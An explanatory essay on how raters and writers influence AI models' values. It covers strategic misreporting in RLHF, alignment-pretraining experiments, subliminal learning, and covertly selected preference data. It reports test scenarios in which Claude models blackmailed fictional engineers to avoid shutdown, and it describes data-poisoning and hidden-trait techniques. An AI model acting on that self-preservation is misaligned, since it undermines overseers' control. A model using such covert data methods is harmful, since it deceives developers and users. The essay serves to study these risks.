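### Raters who exaggerate

Suppose five raters say how cautious a model should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their true views are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer uses the mean, which is 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4, closer to what that rater wants. The median, or middle value, would stay at 5. The rater could only lower it, by reporting a number below 5.

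The median has two weaknesses. It ignores how far raters are from the middle, so if three raters favour 4 and two favour 10, the median is 4, while the mean is 6.4. A rater can also shift it by opening accounts under false names. If the rater who favours 8 opens two more accounts and reports 8 from each, the median rises from 5 to 6.

In practice, raters mostly compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to estimate a reward r, a score that predicts which answers people prefer, and then trains the model to earn high rewards. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

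$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

A rater whose reward for option a is 1 higher than for the alternative should choose a about 73% of the time. A rater who chooses a every time appears to have a much stronger preference, so raters can exaggerate their preferences by always choosing the option they favor.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that existing methods for combining diverse preferences reward this kind of misreporting. In one of their examples, one rater cares only about, say, brevity, and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. With honest ratings, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity,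 A's apparent value falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the model learns to give B. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

### What a strategyproof method costs

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. By a classic theorem about voting, such a rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof rule gives k raters at most 1/k of the benefit they could have had, which is 1% for 100 raters.

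Their own method escapes this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the model's answers independently. The example of A and B breaks this assumption, because the model can become briefer only by giving up accuracy. The method has three steps:

1. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, it takes the median weight across raters, allowing for every value within those margins.
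3. It trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable of these medians.

With d qualities and n comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the temptation. The cost in accuracy is the gap between the trained model and the one that would serve the raters best on average. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the relevant answers, it is at most

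$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The √(d/k) term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more raters join. The other term comes from errors in estimating each rater's weights, and it grows with the number of raters. With 10 qualities (d) and 1,000 raters (k), the first term is 0.1. Each rater would have to make a billion comparisons to make the second term equally small. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real loss could be far smaller, but the argument for the method relies on proofs.

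A developer can also stop raters from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a majority vote on each question the model will face is strategyproof, because a vote can only push that answer in the direction the voter chooses. Following a randomly chosen rater is also strategyproof, and a single model can reproduce the average effect of doing so. Ordinary RLHF approaches this result if raters always pick the answer they prefer and each supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question. Like the median, these rules give no extra weight to a rater who cares a great deal about the issue.

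This work describes what strategic raters could do, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters have reason to answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Many real raters are inconsistent rather than strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing inconsistent raters could even help a manipulator, whose answers would look reliable if they always pushed in the same direction.

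Raters may also have limited power over a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on two popular sets of preference data hardly changed a model's stances on subjects such as abortion. Fine-tuning on example conversations had already set those stances.

### How text about AI changes a model

Writers can also influence a model earlier, during pretraining, when it learns from a very large amount of general text. The best evidence that this text affects how a model behaves comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For some models, they added synthetic text, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems either behaved well or misbehaved in high-stakes situations. This text included articles, lecture transcripts and stories.

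They then asked each model what it would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
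|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 15% |

The added text covered situations like those in the questions. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, text about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate from 40% to 6% before further training. Text about misbehaving AI, added throughout, had no effect on that set.

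After further training, the model exposed early to bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to remove later. Someone who flooded the web with stories of treacherous AI could therefore achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

Timing mattered a great deal. The text added only at the end came to 500 million tokens, which was less than 0.1% of all the training data but half of the data in the final stage. Unlike an outside writer, a developer can arrange this. The versions with text added throughout used 5.5 billion tokens. A writer who publishes 10 million words in a lifetime produces about 13 million tokens, so matching that amount would take roughly 400 such writers, even for a model much smaller than commercial ones.

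The questions had only two possible answers, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. But Anthropic, a commercial developer, has reported something similar. *Teaching Claude why* discusses tests in which the company's Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs for one model. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour came largely from pretraining. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. A reduced version of the training Anthropic does after pretraining barely lowered the rate of such behaviour, which suggests that pretraining is the source but does not identify the texts responsible.

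### People who write for future models

Some writers already publish with future models in mind. The economist Tyler Cowen writes partly to teach AI systems about things he cares about, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing erase their values and preferences from future models. In an interview quoted by The American Scholar, Gwern called writing a way of voting on what AI becomes.

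Aaron Silverbook has tried to influence models' values by publishing large amounts of fiction for them to train on. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that training sets held about 700 million words of fiction about badly behaved AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI. Since a language model could write a novel for a few dollars, he reckoned that $7,000 would double the amount of favourable fiction. With the help of a $5,000 grant, he released 5,000 AI-generated novels about a friendly, helpful AI.

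Silverbook then released 40,000 stories about angelic beings devoted to humanity. A model told it was one of these beings might escape the bad reputation of AI in fiction. *Special Persona Training*, his report on the project, calls the first results mildly positive. But dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories, and he became more pessimistic about using fiction. Tice and colleagues also got poor results from stories, perhaps because so much of a story is plot and scenery. Anthropic had more success combining stories with documents about the values it wanted Claude to have.

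In all these experiments, researchers deliberately put the text into a model, so the results don't show that anyone has changed a commercial model's values by posting on the open web. There are also good reasons to doubt that this would work. In *Writing For The AIs*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of an essay in favour of atheism. He argues that the essay will have almost no effect if a model averages everything written about religion, and that a model able to reason through the question itself won't need it. In either case, AI companies will probably train the model to be neutral on religion. Goedecke, a blogger who wants models to pass on his ideas, also thinks that writing to shape their personalities is pointless.

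### Why attribution offers little protection

A model's values usually come from text by many people. Tice and colleagues, for example, used a filter to remove text about AI, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents. Attribution can rank that many documents by influence, but each one's effect is likely to be tiny and hard to separate from the others'.

Attribution works better on the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that training on just the 10–20% of examples ranked as most misaligned could make a model substantially more "evil" than training on the full dataset. A developer could remove those examples or question whoever supplied them. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differed between models, and could not explain what made them influential. A list made for one model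 may therefore not work well for another.

Payment schemes can also miss changes in a model's values, because their validation sets mostly measure ability. In Tice and colleagues' results, after further training, the model given text about misbehaving AI at the end averaged 0.49 on seven standard benchmarks, the same as the model trained on ordinary text, but it chose the misaligned action in 46% of scenarios, compared with 35% for the other model. A developer that paid for benchmark scores would have had no reason to pay the supplier of the text about misbehaving AI less. It could add questions about values to its validation set, but it would then have to decide which answers deserve payment, and contributors could tailor their text to those questions.

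### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even reading every document may not reveal what a dataset will teach a model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal, although the word never appears in its fine-tuning data.

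The teacher model's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and a student model that learns to imitate those choices can pick up the preference too. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding with an openly available model.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but only for some sizes of add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

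*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the problem is broader. It found that preferences for trees and colours could pass between small models with different starting parameters, training data or designs. The effect was statistically significant for six preferences taken together, but not for each one in every setting.

A related technique matters more for raters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how Aden-Ali and colleagues took ordinary comparisons between answers and selected those where telling a model to have a certain trait made it favour the winning answer more strongly. The selected comparisons looked unrelated to the trait, but training on them produced it, even in other models. A dishonest supplier could do the same without falsifying any ratings. The paper also offers a partial defence, a method that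 infers a written description of the hidden trait from such a dataset.

### Fair participation or corruption

Gwern compares writing for models to voting, which makes it sound like a civic duty, and Cowen points out that anyone who posts in public is already doing it. The blogger kody-w gives ideas distinctive names so that models will learn them, and also considers this fair (*Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, 2026). Alexander likes the idea of shifting an AI towards his values, but it also gives him the creeps. He suspects that an AI would need basic principles such as freedom and fairness before it took any interest in people's values, and that he shouldn't impose his more personal values on others. Unlike readers, who can put down a book they dislike, a model's users may never learn whose views shaped it.

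Openness is one way to tell persuasion from manipulation. Silverbook announced his plan and published the stories, so a developer who dislikes them can filter them out. This safeguard weakens once other sites copy the stories without naming the source. An author who is open about their aims may also miss part of their own story's message. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quotes Gwern's observation that many AI-written stories in a contest could be read as allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more autonomy, which most of the judges had not noticed.

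The comparison with voting is weak because an election gives each citizen one vote, while a person's influence over a model can grow with the amount of text they publish. That amount now depends largely on how much computing they can buy. It's hard to say how much text is too much, since newspapers, churches and governments have always published more than individuals. A stronger objection is that when one author poses as many, as GEO vendors do with their networks of accounts, a model may learn that a fringe view is common.

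The cases differ more clearly in whether they involve deception. A rater who thinks the right score is 10 and reports 10 moves the mean as far as one who thinks it is 8 and reports 10, but only the second gives the developer false information. Likewise, an invented survey about robots is deceptive, unlike a novel about a kind robot. Selection is the hard case because every comparison in a dataset like the one Aden-Ali and colleagues built can be genuine. A supplier who passes off such a selected dataset as an ordinary sample is still deceiving the developer.

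Data poisoning by definition works against the developer's wishes, so whether something counts as poisoning would depend on the developer's consent. Tice and colleagues chose to train on stories that Silverbook's team supplied, so those stories did not poison their models. But many developers train on writers' work without asking, so they are in a weak position to insist that writers ask them first. The developer's consent also does not protect users. If a developer secretly let a sponsor shape its model's values, users would have good reason to call that corruption.

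By this standard, an essayist who openly argues for a cause is taking part in public debate, even if the intended reader is a machine. It is manipulation to submit false ratings, hide how data was selected or invent networks of authors, however good the cause.

### What later training can correct

Developers can override much of what a model absorbs from the web. Anthropic trained a model on examples of good conduct in scenarios very similar to its tests, but this only reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasons for behaving well to the examples reduced it to 3%. Anthropic also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about its constitution, a published description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and models that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others throughout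 later reinforcement learning.

The same malleability makes a developer's chosen values vulnerable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model with about 110 billion parameters a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, using 190 million tokens of text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

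Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining lasted, while Baines and colleagues found that a similar kind of training was easy to undo. The results probably differ because the further training in Tice and colleagues' study mostly concerned other matters, such as refusing to help with misuse, whereas Baines and colleagues' 164 examples directly contradicted the charter. If so, a value that a writer plants on the web can survive as long as nobody trains against it, and a few paid contributors to fine-tuning could have more influence than thousands of bloggers. Narrow backdoors similarly let a small amount of data have a large effect, since they need only a few hundred documents.

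Written principles also carry over imperfectly to situations the examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model to follow five of the charter's seven rules. It had seen the other two only as written rules, and it followed them 53% of the time. A model that had never seen the charter followed them 19% of the time. Baines and colleagues caution that leading AI companies may use better methods.

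Outsiders can use a published constitution to check whether a model behaves as its developer promised, but asking the model about its values is a poor way to check. After the 164 examples had shifted Baines and colleagues' model towards profit, it could still recite the charter, and its answers favoured following rules over making money about as often as before. The researchers saw the change only when they gave the model a choice in which following the charter cost more.
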